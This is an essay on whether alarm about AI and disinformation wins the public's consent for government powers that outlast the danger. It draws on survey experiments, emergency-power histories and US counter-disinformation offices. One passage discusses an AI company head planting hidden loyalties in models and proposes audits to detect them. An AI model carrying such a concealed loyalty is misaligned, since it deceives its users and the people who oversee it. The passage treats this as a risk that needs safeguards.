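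American prosecutors and agencies cannot pursue every violation, and Congress has set harsh penalties on the assumption that they will pursue the serious ones. An AI system that detected every visa overstay or minor breach of a regulation would make the same laws far more severe without any change by Congress. AI could also give a president more control over officials. Staff could train a model on the president's speeches and orders, then use it to check every memo in the government for agreement with the president's presumed wishes. Rozenshtein points to an early step in this direction. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, which the Trump administration set up to cut the federal workforce, used an AI model to sort employees' replies to an email offering them deferred resignation.

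Rozenshtein also expects emergencies to become permanent. Wars and economic crises eventually pass, but AI gives hostile states and criminals a lasting ability to attack power grids and banks, so a president could always point to a current threat. Secrecy would make this harder to check. He borrows the legal scholar Ashley Deeks's idea of a "double black box", in which AI that even its designers cannot fully explain operates inside programmes that are already classified. Propaganda is another of his five mechanisms. The First Amendment does not limit the government's own speech, and AI makes it almost free to produce tailored messages in large numbers.

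Rozenshtein's argument is a forecast, and its most vivid episodes, such as an American AI system launching a cyberattack before any officer knows of it, are invented. The propaganda scenario looks less certain after the field experiment with the hidden instruction, because people who seldom discuss politics with a chatbot are hard to reach that way. Still, Rozenshtein worries mainly about propaganda drowning out other voices, which requires volume more than skilful argument. He admits he is more confident in his diagnosis than in his remedies. He also notes that lawyers and Congress reined in presidents after Watergate, and that lawyers won rulings against indefinite detention after the September 2001 attacks.

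Here, unlike with faked videos, the people who might misuse AI to gather power include those who would gain power in an emergency. This matters for the five-premise argument because an official who warns that AI threatens self-government and asks for exceptional authority in response is asking for what Rozenshtein and Davidson's team fear. The researchers' warnings are a reason to limit authority. Rozenshtein proposes short time limits on emergency declarations and an inspector general with access to classified systems. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, wants Congress to approve advanced AI before the executive branch uses it in the functions most open to abuse.

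The person gathering power could be the head of an AI company, so limiting government is not enough. Someone outside the company needs the authority to inspect its models for hidden loyalties, which is itself a considerable power. Davidson and colleagues accept this, and recommend auditing for secret loyalties and sharing access to the strongest systems among several parties. By their reasoning, public authority over AI companies can be strong as long as whoever orders an inspection does not also control the models.

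### What an alarming article does to its readers

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch tested whether warnings change what people will accept. On 9 May 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, they surveyed 1,790 Americans from an online panel. They randomly assigned 596 people to read an alarming article about the dangers of online disinformation, 590 to read a balanced article, and 604 to read nothing. The balanced article cited the same studies as the alarming one, but added others showing that disinformation reaches few people and has limited effects. Everyone then answered questions on a seven-point scale.

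The figures below are differences from the group that read nothing, in points on that scale. The brackets show the range of effects that fit the data. If the range includes zero, the article may have had no effect.

| Outcome | Alarming article | Balanced article |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing disinformation as a problem | +0.17 (0.03 to 0.32) | −0.81 (−0.98 to −0.63) |
| Support for restricting speech online | +0.19 (0.01 to 0.38) | +0.02 (−0.16 to 0.20) |
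| Satisfaction with how American democracy works | −0.19 (−0.37 to −0.01) | 0.00 (−0.18 to 0.19) |
| Support for democracy as a system | −0.03 (−0.14 to 0.09) | +0.04 (−0.08 to 0.15) |
| Accepting election results | −0.10 (−0.32 to 0.12) | +0.08 (−0.14 to 0.30) |

One question about speech was whether the government should restrict false information online even if this limited people's freedom to publish or read. The alarming article made readers slightly more willing to give up some freedom of expression and slightly less satisfied with their democracy. It did not make them less attached to democracy itself or less willing to accept an election result, although Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had predicted the latter.

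The two harmful effects are each about a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale, with uncertainty ranges that stop just short of zero. They may be small partly because there was little room for more alarm, as people who had read nothing already rated the problem at 5.6 out of 7. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suspect that years of warnings had raised concern before the experiment and that the effects of repeated exposure add up, but an experiment with a single article cannot show this. Repeated warnings might equally have less effect as people grow used to them.

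The balanced article reduced the sense of threat almost five times as much as the alarming article raised it, yet it did not reduce support for restricting speech at all. This is puzzling, because if fear drives people to accept restrictions, calming them should have made them less accepting. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people demand more protection when alarmed more readily than they give it up when reassured. If so, public support for a power could outlast the fear that produced it, which would help the power outlast the danger that prompted it. Another possible explanation is that the rise in support for restrictions was partly chance. The data don't show which explanation is right.

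A later European study confirms part of this. *Too Much Alarmism*, by Eberl, Heřmanová and colleagues, tested alarming, balanced and reassuring messages about misinformation on about 2,300 people in each of two countries, Austria and the Czech Republic. According to preliminary results, the alarming messages made people see a greater threat to democracy and left them more polarized than the other messages did. But no message changed satisfaction with democracy, which had declined in the American experiment. The abstract lists no measure of support for restricting speech, so the finding that matters most to critics of alarm still rests mainly on the American experiment. People who read the balanced message, which acknowledged the threat and stressed what individuals can do, became more willing to speak up against false claims.

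Some warnings protect people. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, an experiment with 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026, ChatGPT argued against participants' mistaken beliefs about economics. It was less persuasive when the researchers had first warned people that its training data favoured the other party. Such a warning requires no new power, since people act on it by being more sceptical. It also had a downside here, because the chatbot was defending the consensus among economists.

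### From campaign fakes to a halt on all AI

In April 2024, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Alexander Wuttke surveyed 1,199 Americans about 15 ways a campaign might use AI. About 72% worried about deepfakes that attack an opponent, and about 50% worried about AI that helps a campaign allocate its resources. In June they ran an experiment with 1,985 people. Some read about campaigns using AI to deceive, others read about campaigns using it to reach voters or run their offices, and a control group read nothing.

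Participants were then asked whether everyone should immediately pause developing and using powerful AI systems. In the control group 29% agreed, compared with 38% of people who had read about deceptive campaigns. These readers also wanted stricter oversight of AI in elections and felt they had less control over their own lives, but they did not think elections were any less fair.

A third study, of 4,451 people, tested whether deceptive use of AI hurts a party's standing with voters. Democrats, Republicans and independents read that candidates from one of the two parties had used AI deceptively. Respondents from both parties disapproved even when the candidates were from their own party, but no group lowered its opinion of the offending party by a meaningful amount. Support for halting AI rose among Democrats whichever party they had read about. In the control group, support was higher among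 Republicans (39%) than among Democrats (28%).

This spillover bears on the second and third premises, that the audience accepts the alarm and that the power granted is wider than the danger. After reading about fake recordings and impersonated candidates, some participants favoured stopping work that includes medical research and translation. Some of the public was therefore ready to accept a measure much wider than the danger from the start, whereas critics usually imagine that officials widen a power after obtaining it. An official who wanted broad authority over AI would not have to exaggerate the threat to elections, because a true account of campaign fakes could win support for a far broader measure.

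Voters apparently do not punish parties for using fakes, which makes this worse. If they did, campaigns would have a reason to stop and there would be less need for new law. Instead, a party can gain whatever advantage a fake brings, while the public directs its anger at AI developers, most of whom had nothing to do with the fake.

The experiment did not compare alarming and balanced versions of the same facts, so it shows how people respond to information about deception but does not isolate the effect of an alarming tone. A person who learns that campaigns already misuse AI may sensibly become more wary of it in general. Some respondents may also have used the question to register disapproval without wanting an actual halt. A halt limits companies, and it grants authority only when someone must enforce it. The survey did not ask people whom they would trust to do that.

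### Worry that was there already

By late 2026, most Americans already agreed with warnings about AI. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, and 8% thought too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

Because so many people already accept the danger, the second premise of the critics of alarm is easier to meet, but it is also harder to blame a particular framing for a new power. If most people were worried before the minister spoke, years of news or their own experience with chatbots may explain their consent better than the speech does.

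Worry about AI also does not imply support for any particular measure. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may want safety tests, a temporary halt or an emergency agency, and may not trust the government with any of them. Neither poll question mentioned democracy. The 73% who fear for human survival have a very different concern from a faked recording of a senator, so their fear does not justify a speech law.

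Finally, public support for a policy does not make it law. Almost three in ten people in the 2024 control group already favoured stopping the development of powerful AI, and companies have kept building more powerful models since. A policy often depends on the acceptance of a much smaller group than the public. A president who signs an executive order needs officials to carry it out and courts not to strike it down, and the researchers surveyed neither officials nor judges. To show that a warning led legislators to grant a power, someone would have to find out what they were told in committee, what they asked for and how they voted.

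## Emergency powers: what happens after they are granted

Once a legislature or a president has granted a power, its holder may widen it, keep it too long or escape correction. Most powers over AI are too new to show how often this happens. Emergency powers are much older, and historians, lawyers and economists have studied how governments used them.

An emergency power lets an authority bypass normal procedures or limits while a declared emergency lasts. These powers differ in who declares the emergency, who confirms it, what the holder may do, and who ends it.

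About 90% of constitutions answer at least some of these questions. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, a chapter by the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, compares 351 past and present constitutions. Among countries with emergency provisions, the share that let the head of state declare an emergency rose from 59% in 1950 to 81% in 2017. The accepted grounds also grew. The share of provisions that named natural disasters rose from about 7% to 38% over the same period, and the share that named a threat to the constitutional system rose from zero to 4%.

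Checks on these powers grew too, but more slowly. The share of provisions that require a second body to approve the declaration rose from 44% to 56%. In 1979 just under 19% of constitutions set a time limit and required the legislature to approve any extension, and by 2017 about 36% did. Only 17 countries have ever dropped their emergency provisions, usually because they abolished the whole constitution, and all but Austria later brought them back.

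The chapter leaves out powers that legislatures grant by ordinary statute, as in the United States. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* explains that the National Emergencies Act of 1976 covers how a president declares an emergency, but other laws determine what the president can then do. One of those laws lets the president waive rules on dumping garbage at sea. A statute can be tailored to one kind of crisis, and a legislature can amend it more easily than a constitution. But emergency statutes accumulate over decades, and legislators never vote on them as a whole.

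These were the formal rules in Germany's Weimar Republic, in France after the 2015 terrorist attacks, and in the United States today.

| | Weimar Germany, Article 48 | France, 2015–2017 | United States, National Emergencies Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who declares | The president, with a minister's signature | The cabinet | The president |
| Who confirms | Nobody | Parliament, after 12 days | Nobody |
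| What the holder may do | Take any steps needed to restore order, use the army and suspend seven basic rights | Search homes without a judge's warrant, confine people to their homes, ban gatherings | Use any power that another statute attaches to an emergency |
| Who ends it | The president, or parliament by majority vote | The cabinet, or parliament by declining to extend it | The president, by ending it or not renewing it each year, or Congress, usually with two-thirds of both chambers |

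### Weimar Germany: a vague trigger

Article 48 of Germany's 1919 constitution let the president act when public order was "seriously disturbed or endangered", but the constitution did not define those words. The article called for a further law to settle the details, which the Reichstag, the national parliament, never passed. Friedrich Ebert, the first president, used the article more than a hundred times, at first mainly against uprisings and later also to deal with economic troubles. Its use probably helped the republic survive 1923, the year of hyperinflation and Hitler's failed putsch.

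By 1930, the conditions for using emergency powers in Germany were interpreted loosely enough to cover a budget dispute. In July the Reichstag rejected Chancellor Heinrich Brüning's finance bill, and President Paul von Hindenburg enacted its contents by emergency decree. The Reichstag used its power to repeal the decree. Hindenburg then dissolved the Reichstag and issued a new version while there was no parliament to object. In the election that followed, the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107. In 1932 the Reichstag passed five laws, while Hindenburg issued about sixty emergency decrees.

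Under the constitution, parliament could end any emergency measure by a simple majority, but this check failed because another article let the president dissolve parliament. According to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, no emergency provisions from before 1950 expressly barred a government from dissolving the legislature during an emergency, and only 15% did by 2017.

On 28 February 1933, the day after fire destroyed the Reichstag building, Hindenburg signed a decree for Hitler's new government that suspended seven basic rights "until further notice". Its stated purpose was defence against Communist violence, but the police soon used it against Social Democrats and trade unionists as well. They also arrested Communist deputies, who were therefore absent when the Reichstag passed the Enabling Act in March. That act let the cabinet make laws without parliament. The February decree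 stayed in force until 1945.

Article 48 was only one cause of the Weimar Republic's collapse. From July 1932 the Nazis and Communists together held more than half the seats in parliament and would not support any democratic government, so some rule by decree was hard to avoid. But by then, two years of rule by decree had accustomed officials and voters to government without parliament.

### France: new targets, then ordinary law

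On 13 November 2015, gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris. The government declared a state of emergency that night, under a 1955 law passed during the Algerian war. Over the next two years the authorities ordered more than 4,400 searches without a judge's warrant, most of them in the first few months, and issued more than 700 house-arrest orders. Amnesty International reported early in 2016 that more than 3,200 searches had led to only a handful of terrorism investigations, though officials pointed out that the police had also seized hundreds of weapons.

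Within two weeks the government was using house arrest on people with no connection to terrorism. It confined at least 24 climate activists to their home areas during the United Nations climate conference in Paris, which opened at the end of November. Some of them sued, and in December the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, upheld the orders. It held that the danger a person posed did not have to be the one that had prompted the emergency. Under the law, officials needed only serious reasons to think that someone threatened security and public order.

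The new targets were therefore lawful from the start, because parliament had required a grave danger to declare the emergency but had not required each use of the power to address that danger. Officials next used the power against demonstrators. By Amnesty's count, they issued 639 orders barring individuals from public gatherings up to May 2017, 574 of which concerned protests against changes to labour law.

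Parliament extended the emergency six times. On 14 July 2016 President François Hollande announced that it would end that month. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and parliament then voted to extend the emergency for another six months. At that point it would have been hard to argue that the danger had passed.

The emergency ended on 1 November 2017, when a new counter-terrorism law kept four of the main emergency powers: searching homes, restricting people's movements, closing places of worship and setting up security zones. The new law was narrower. Officials could use these measures only to prevent terrorism, which would have ruled out confining the climate activists. They needed a judge's permission for a search, and they could restrict a person to a town but not to a house. But they no longer had to declare an emergency first. Parliament originally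 set the measures to expire at the end of 2020 and made them permanent in 2021.

French officials had to answer for these powers throughout. People under house arrest went to court, and the Constitutional Council struck down several provisions, including one that let the police copy computer data during searches. France therefore does not fit the fifth premise of the five-premise argument, that nobody can correct the holder, though it does fit the third, that a power reaches beyond the danger named, and arguably the fourth, that it lasts longer than the danger.

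### The United States: emergencies that accumulate

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act partly to clear away old emergencies. A Senate committee formed in 1973 had found four still in force, including one Franklin Roosevelt declared over the banks in 1933 (Little, History.com). The act ended them and let Congress terminate future emergencies by a vote that needed no presidential signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in another case that such votes were unconstitutional, so Congress now needs two-thirds of both chambers to end an emergency over a president's veto (Diamond, *One Emergency After Another*, 2026). In 2019 both chambers voted to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and Trump vetoed the resolution.

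The Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to June 2026, 47 of them made or renewed within the previous year. Of those 47, one dates from 1979, five from the 1990s, nine from the 2000s, 15 from the 2010s and 17 from the 2020s. In August 2026 Trump declared another, over the electricity grid, in the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026). In September he renewed the emergency declared after the September 2001 attacks, as Zhang reported in *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* (2026).

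In November 1979, ten days after Iranian students took American diplomats hostage, President Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency that is now the oldest still in force. Iran freed the hostages in January 1981, but Carter's order had named the danger as "the situation in Iran", a phrase broad enough to apply long after their release. An emergency declared in 2003 protected an Iraqi development fund from lawsuits. The government withdrew that protection in 2014 but kept the emergency, and Trump renewed it in May 2026.

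Most of these emergencies have little effect on Americans' own rights. They rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president block foreign property and transactions, and they mainly support sanctions. A power that presidents renew for decades is no longer an emergency power in any ordinary sense. Even if a sanctions programme needs to last that long, Congress could have written a permanent sanctions law with its own limits.

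The main danger of emergency powers is that a president can put an old statute to a new use. In 2025, Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used the 1977 International Emergency Economic Powers Act to impose tariffs. According to the American Society of International Law, the rates were up to 25% on goods from Canada and Mexico, up to 145% on some Chinese goods, and at least 10% on imports from every trading partner. In February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held 6 to 3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the act does not authorize tariffs (Hickey, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*, 2026).

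The ruling did limit the president's power, but it was late and narrow. Lower courts had already ruled against the tariffs but paused their own decisions (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so importers kept paying for about a year. The emergencies also stayed in effect, and Trump renewed the one over trade deficits in March 2026, a month after losing the case. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers* warns that a president might still use the 1977 act to impose embargoes or quotas.

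Judges will rule on whether a statute permits a particular measure, but often decline to rule on whether an emergency exists. According to Diamond, the declaration alone unlocks nearly 100 statutory provisions that have no other meaningful condition. On the first day of his second term, Trump declared an emergency over insufficient energy supply, and agencies have since relied on it to keep coal plants open and shorten environmental reviews. The administration has also tried to block wind power, which would add to supply. Diamond concludes that the emergency is a way around environmental law, and the treatment of wind power is good evidence for this.

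These statutes have limits, and some of the most important protect elections. Morales-Doyle (2026), in *Trump Can’t Use Emergency Powers to Interfere with Elections*, argues that no declaration would let a president seize voting machines or send troops to polling places. If so, the draft order that Trump's allies circulated early in 2026 would have been unlawful, although a court might have had to rule on it within days.

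### Hungary: decree without an end date

On 30 March 2020, Hungary's parliament let Prime Minister Viktor Orbán rule by decree with no end date. The law also allowed prison sentences of up to five years for pandemic reporting that the authorities considered false. Orbán gave up the decree power that June, but further emergencies followed. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* describes successive and sometimes overlapping emergencies since 2015, over migration, Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine, many of which gave the government powers unrelated to the crisis.

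Hungary's government used emergency powers against new targets and also moved them into ordinary law, since it created its migration emergency through ordinary legislation. Parliament could have checked the government but did not. Orbán's party, Fidesz, controlled the chamber that approved his powers, so its consent did little to restrain him.

### Emergencies that ended

President Barack Obama declared a national emergency over swine flu in October 2009, which let health officials relax some hospital rules, for example to let hospitals treat patients at other sites. Nobody renewed the declaration, so it lapsed after a year, about two months after the World Health Organization declared the pandemic over. The power was narrow, few people gained from keeping it, and it could end without anyone deciding to end it.

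Political pressure can also end an emergency measure. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, President George W. Bush suspended minimum-pay rules in the damaged area for federal construction work. Unions and members of both parties objected, and Bush restored the rules after eight weeks. In April 2023 Congress ended the Covid-19 emergency a month before President Joe Biden had planned to end it. Congress was able to do this because Biden signed its resolution instead of resisting it.

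South Korea stopped a much more dangerous emergency within hours. On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law, banned political activity and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Members got inside with the help of staff and a large crowd and voted to end it. Under a rule much like Weimar's, a South Korean president must lift martial law when a majority of the assembly demands it. But a South Korean president, unlike Weimar's, cannot dissolve the assembly, so Yoon could stop the vote only by force. Some soldiers hesitated, which the Israel Democracy Institute counts among the reasons he failed.

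### Do emergencies cause democratic decline?

These cases may be unusual, so political scientists have looked for patterns across many countries. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracies were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency than without one. The first edition, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the figure at 59%.

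*Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019) describes the earlier version of the two researchers' method. They started with the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based in Sweden, in which more than 3,000 experts rate the health of each country's democracy. The ratings contained 54 cases in which a democracy eroded substantially or broke down. The researchers matched these cases to records of declared emergencies, then compared democracies with and without an emergency, allowing for other influences such as economic development and inequality.

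The 75% is a relative increase. If a democracy had a hypothetical 2% chance of starting to decline in an ordinary year, the chance would be 3.5% in a year with an emergency. Most emergencies would still pass without lasting damage. But declines that coincided with an emergency were severe, and 86% of them ended in the collapse of democracy.

Emergencies might cause democratic decline by giving leaders the means to weaken courts and opponents under cover of law. Alternatively, a leader who already intends to weaken them might declare an emergency because it is convenient, or a war or economic collapse might produce both the emergency and the decline. Controlling for wealth and inequality cannot separate these explanations, because neither measures what a leader intends. Lührmann and Rooney compared emergencies to a fever, a symptom that may also worsen the illness.

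Turkey fits that description. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, the government had been tightening its control over courts and media well before the failed coup of July 2016. Under the emergency that followed, it jailed more than 40,000 people and dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs, according to Good Authority. Voters approved a new presidential system in a 2017 referendum while the emergency restricted campaigning. The institute's five-country study cannot show how often this happens, because its researchers chose only countries where democracy had already declined. They stress that many democracies have come through emergencies intact.

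Natural disasters offer a better test of whether emergency powers cause democratic backsliding, because politicians cannot arrange them. *Climate Disasters Are Putting Democracies to the Test*, from IGCC, a University of California research institute, covers nearly 100 democracies from the 1970s to 2021. It reports that repeated disasters can cause backsliding, especially where the state struggles to respond to public grievances, and attributes this mainly to emergency measures that are difficult to reverse. But disasters also impoverish people and discredit governments, which may explain some of the backsliding.

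The rules for emergency powers also affect how often leaders declare emergencies. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that governments declare more disaster emergencies where declaring one is politically easier, but found no such effect for emergencies over political turmoil. Rooney's doctoral thesis, *Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict*, raises the worse possibility that strong emergency powers give leaders a reason to provoke conflicts abroad. To test whether the powers cause conflict, Rooney used the level of detail in a country's constitution, which affects how strong its emergency powers are but should not otherwise affect whether it goes to war. The result depends on that assumption, which is hard to verify.

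The pandemic put nearly every government through an emergency at once. In April 2020, *Pandemic Backsliding* (Lührmann, Edgell and Maerz 2020) rated 48 countries at high risk of democratic decline and 34 at medium risk, and found that 47 had adopted emergency measures without endangering democratic standards. Germany, South Korea and Taiwan contained the virus well early on while respecting democratic standards. By the end of the year, V-Dem had found worrying violations of these standards in two-thirds of countries, including nearly half of the democracies (Calcea 2021, *New Statesman*). Both counts describe conduct during the emergency and do not show whether the damage lasted.

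A government can also break its own emergency rules. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examined 853 declarations and classed 115 of them, about 13%, as unlawful. Autocratic governments were more likely than democratic ones to violate the constitution. Surprisingly, declarations were also more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber of the legislature had to approve them.

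One explanation is that each extra requirement gives a hurried government one more rule to break. Another is that countries with a history of abuse may write stricter rules in response. Second chambers may still be useful, since requiring their approval may deter some declarations, which then never enter the data. But the finding does show that adding an approval step on paper does not guarantee that a government will follow it. A lawful declaration does not prove restraint either, since Hungary's parliament approved Orbán's powers by the required vote.

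### The case for strong emergency powers

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule defend broad executive power in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). They argue that governments must trade some liberty for security, and that the right balance shifts when danger grows. In their view, the executive is best placed to find the new balance because it has secret information and can act quickly as a single body. They argue that judges and legislators know less and move slowly, so their second-guessing is likely to lead to deaths without saving much liberty. Posner and Vermeule accept that officials may abuse emergency powers, but point out that officials can abuse ordinary powers too.

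Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule also reject the ratchet theory, which holds that governments restrict liberties in each crisis and never fully restore them. American history partly supports them. Congress passed a harsh law against disloyal speech in 1918 but repealed it in 1920, and Americans had far stronger free-speech rights at the end of the twentieth century than at the beginning, despite several wars. In a later book, *The Executive Unbound*, they argue that elections and public opinion restrain presidents more than statutes do.

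The Brennan Center's list shows that emergencies accumulate, but most of them concern foreign sanctions, so the list does not refute the claim about liberties. The argument about elections is weaker when officials say that democracy itself is in danger, because the powers they ask for often affect campaigns, media or voting, which are the restraints that Posner and Vermeule rely on. Voters can punish a president who overreacts to terrorism only if the president has left elections and the press alone. In Hungary and Turkey, governments used emergency powers while also weakening the press and the courts.

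The need for speed is a good reason to let one person declare an emergency, and it is the main reason people give for proposed powers to shut down dangerous AI models. It is a much weaker reason to let that person decide when the emergency ends, because by then legislators have had time to deliberate. Posner and Vermeule could reply that legislators still know less than the executive about whether the danger has passed. That is often true, but the executive can share what it knows with them, in secret session if necessary.

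Elena Chachko and Katerina Linos, law professors at Berkeley, argue in "Emergency Powers for Good" (*William & Mary Law Review*) that emergency powers can sometimes legitimately bring about lasting reforms that a deadlocked legislature could not pass. One of their examples is the European Union, which used emergency powers to effectively double its budget and start large transfers from northern to southern member states.

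One proposal would replace the usual rule that a measure must be necessary and proportionate to the crisis with two conditions. The measure must have broad agreement across parties and institutions, and it must not burden vulnerable groups disproportionately, even indirectly. The proposal includes three American examples: President Bush's 2008 rescue of the car industry passes the test, while Trump's border wall and Biden's cancellation of student debt fail.

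In *Unlawful Actions for Good*, Kevin Schmidt and Thomas Kimbrell of the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group that campaigns to reform emergency powers, criticize the first condition. They argue that a crisis creates a "mirage of consensus", because frightened people support measures they would otherwise resist and critics fall silent. The measures then outlast the agreement. Schmidt and Kimbrell also dispute the car-industry example. The Senate had voted down a rescue, and many Republicans opposed it, so the agreement amounted to an outgoing president siding with the other party's leaders. Congress had also refused money for the border wall, yet only the wall failed the test.

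In *Emergency Powers Beyond National Security*, Chachko and Linos reply that their critics ignored the second condition, which guards against a consensus driven by fear. They also keep the usual time limits and intend the test for courts in stable democracies with strong checks on power. They concede that Congress did not explicitly approve the car rescue, but think that support from the president, the president-elect and leaders of both parties counts in its favour.

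The critics have the stronger argument about the car rescue, because a standard that counts a measure the Senate had just rejected as having broad consensus will not restrain a determined president. The second condition only partly answers the point about fear. It protects vulnerable groups, but a frightened public could also agree to give an agency lasting control over everyone. The reply to the critics is stronger on time limits, though a time limit ends a power but not necessarily its effects. The EU's emergency borrowing can stop on schedule while member states go on repaying the debt for decades. Such lasting effects are a reason to require more consent before a measure begins, but a government that has spent the money and given up the power has not entrenched its authority.

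## Government bodies against disinformation and how their remits changed

A government has to declare an emergency before it can use emergency powers, so people at least know when the emergency began. Governments usually counter false information more quietly, by setting up an office or giving an existing one a new task, with no declaration to renew or revoke. Observers can't tell whether such an office has outgrown its purpose unless they know what the purpose was, and with disinformation the purpose is unusually hard to define.

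### Why disinformation is hard to write into a mandate

Researchers commonly define disinformation as false or misleading information spread deliberately, so officials who apply the definition have to decide whether a claim is false and what the person spreading it intended. Jungherr (2024), in *Foundational questions for the regulation of digital disinformation*, explains that both are difficult because nobody yet knows in a fast-moving crisis which claims will turn out to be false, and anonymous accounts hide their owners' motives. He expects that, in practice, a claim will count as factual if it matches what governments and recognised authorities have declared. That is often sensible, but it works badly when people are disputing those same authorities. A hostile campaign can also divide a country with true stories, so a mandate against malicious campaigns will reach some true statements.

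Many of the claims these bodies assess are about the government, so officials have a stake in the verdict. Jungherr also observes that public debate about disinformation focuses on foreign actors and ordinary users and largely leaves out falsehoods from a country's own leaders. An office that reports to those leaders has little reason to correct the imbalance.

It is also hard to tell whether such an office is succeeding. Its goal is to prevent false beliefs, and nobody can count beliefs that never formed. It can count the posts it reported or the officials it trained, but those numbers measure effort. *Real Danger or Moral Panic* (2025), from the German research centre CAIS, notes the lack of evidence that disinformation sways elections. That does not settle the matter, because an office could cite it as proof of its success and critics as proof that nobody needed the office.

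A mandate restricted to foreign propaganda can still lead officials to track their own citizens' speech. The restriction is appealing because a foreign government has no claim to a say in another country's elections, but foreign propaganda works only if local people read it and pass it on. When an American who believes a Russian story shares it with friends, the post is American speech, and an official tracing the story will end up with a list of Americans. The EU's definition of foreign information manipulation and interference covers behaviour that merely has the potential to harm "values, procedures and political processes", including behaviour by the foreign power's local proxies.

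### The Global Engagement Center

The US State Department set up the Global Engagement Center in 2016 to counter terrorist propaganda, building on an office from 2011. Within a year Congress had extended its task to propaganda by foreign states such as Russia. By 2022 it had 167 staff, most of them contractors, and an annual budget of over $74 million, according to The Washington Times (2022).

This first change expanded the center's remit, but Congress voted for it openly. The dispute is over whether the center later turned from foreign propaganda to Americans' own speech without such a vote. Fox 29's *State Department shuts down disinformation office targeting Russia, China, Iran* reports that the center occasionally called out domestic websites and accounts that it believed were amplifying foreign propaganda.

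The more serious accusation came in a lawsuit by two conservative news sites, The Daily Wire and The Federalist, together with the state of Texas. The center had supported NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index, two organisations that rate the reliability of news sites. Both had given the two sites poor ratings, which the sites said cost them advertising. DiResta (2026) reports in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don’t—Establish* that the Global Disinformation Index won a $100,000 award in a contest the center ran in 2021. NewsGuard declared that none of its State Department money had paid for its domestic ratings. The plaintiffs acknowledged this declaration but argued that by supporting a firm's foreign work and promoting the firm in an official directory of tools, the government also became responsible for its domestic work.

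No court decided whether the critics were right. DiResta thinks neither this case nor *Murthy v. Missouri* came close to proving a censorship regime. She has a stake in the matter because she helped lead a Stanford research project that worked with federal officials on election rumours, and the same critics accused that project of censorship. But her account of what the courts did and did not decide is easy to check against the rulings.

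The Global Engagement Center's best defence is that its work was overwhelmingly foreign. The State Department inspector general's *Inspection of the Global Engagement Center* (2022) credited it with "significant work to counter disinformation overseas". The inspectors made 18 recommendations, and the center accepted all of them. According to The Washington Times, their main complaint was that the center was failing to lead the rest of the government, which is nearly the opposite of overreach. On this evidence, the center's mandate did expand, but only marginally into domestic speech. The center also proved possible to remove, since Congress let its legal authority expire in December 2024, as KSL's *US State Department closing office aimed at countering foreign disinformation* reports.

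### CISA and *Murthy v. Missouri*

The case that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) outgrew its mandate is stronger. The Department of Homeland Security classed election systems as critical infrastructure in January 2017, after Russia interfered in the 2016 election, and Congress created CISA in 2018 to protect such infrastructure. Rumours can damage an election, as can attacks on voting systems, and the department had a task force on foreign influence. During the 2020 election, CISA forwarded state and local election officials' reports of false posts to social media companies. Many of the posts came from Americans. In January 2021, the agency replaced the foreign influence task force with a team that dealt with false information from any source, as well as "malinformation", meaning facts used out of context to mislead.

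CISA's work expanded from attacks on voting systems to what citizens said about those systems, and from foreign sources to domestic ones. Congress never voted on either change. CISA later pulled back, and by the 2022 election it had stopped forwarding posts to social media platforms.

CISA had a respectable reason for its work. A post that gives the wrong polling date can cause people to miss the vote, whoever wrote it, and local officials had no easy way to reach the platforms. CISA told the companies it was not asking them to remove anything and they should apply their own rules. It also showed some independence from the government of the day. In November 2020 it publicly contradicted President Trump's claims of a stolen election, and Trump dismissed its director, Chris Krebs.

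Missouri, Louisiana and several individuals sued CISA, the White House, the Surgeon General and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. They argued that officials had pressed the platforms into removing lawful posts, mostly about Covid-19. A district judge largely agreed and issued a sweeping order against the government. An appeals court narrowed the order, and in June 2024 the Supreme Court overturned it by 6 votes to 3.

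Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, which requires an injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy. Most of them could not trace the removal of their posts to anything an official had said. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate content and often used their own judgment. The plaintiff with the strongest case, a health activist, could barely link past restrictions to the government and could not show that more were likely. Barrett also wrote that many of the district judge's factual findings appeared to be "clearly erroneous".

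The court therefore did not decide whether officials had broken the law. Three dissenting justices thought they had, and the Louisiana Attorney General quotes their phrase "blatantly unconstitutional". The dissent focused on White House officials' demands on Facebook over vaccine posts. It is fair to separate these from the reports CISA forwarded, because a company will find it much harder to refuse the president's staff, who can threaten it with new laws, than an agency with no power over it.

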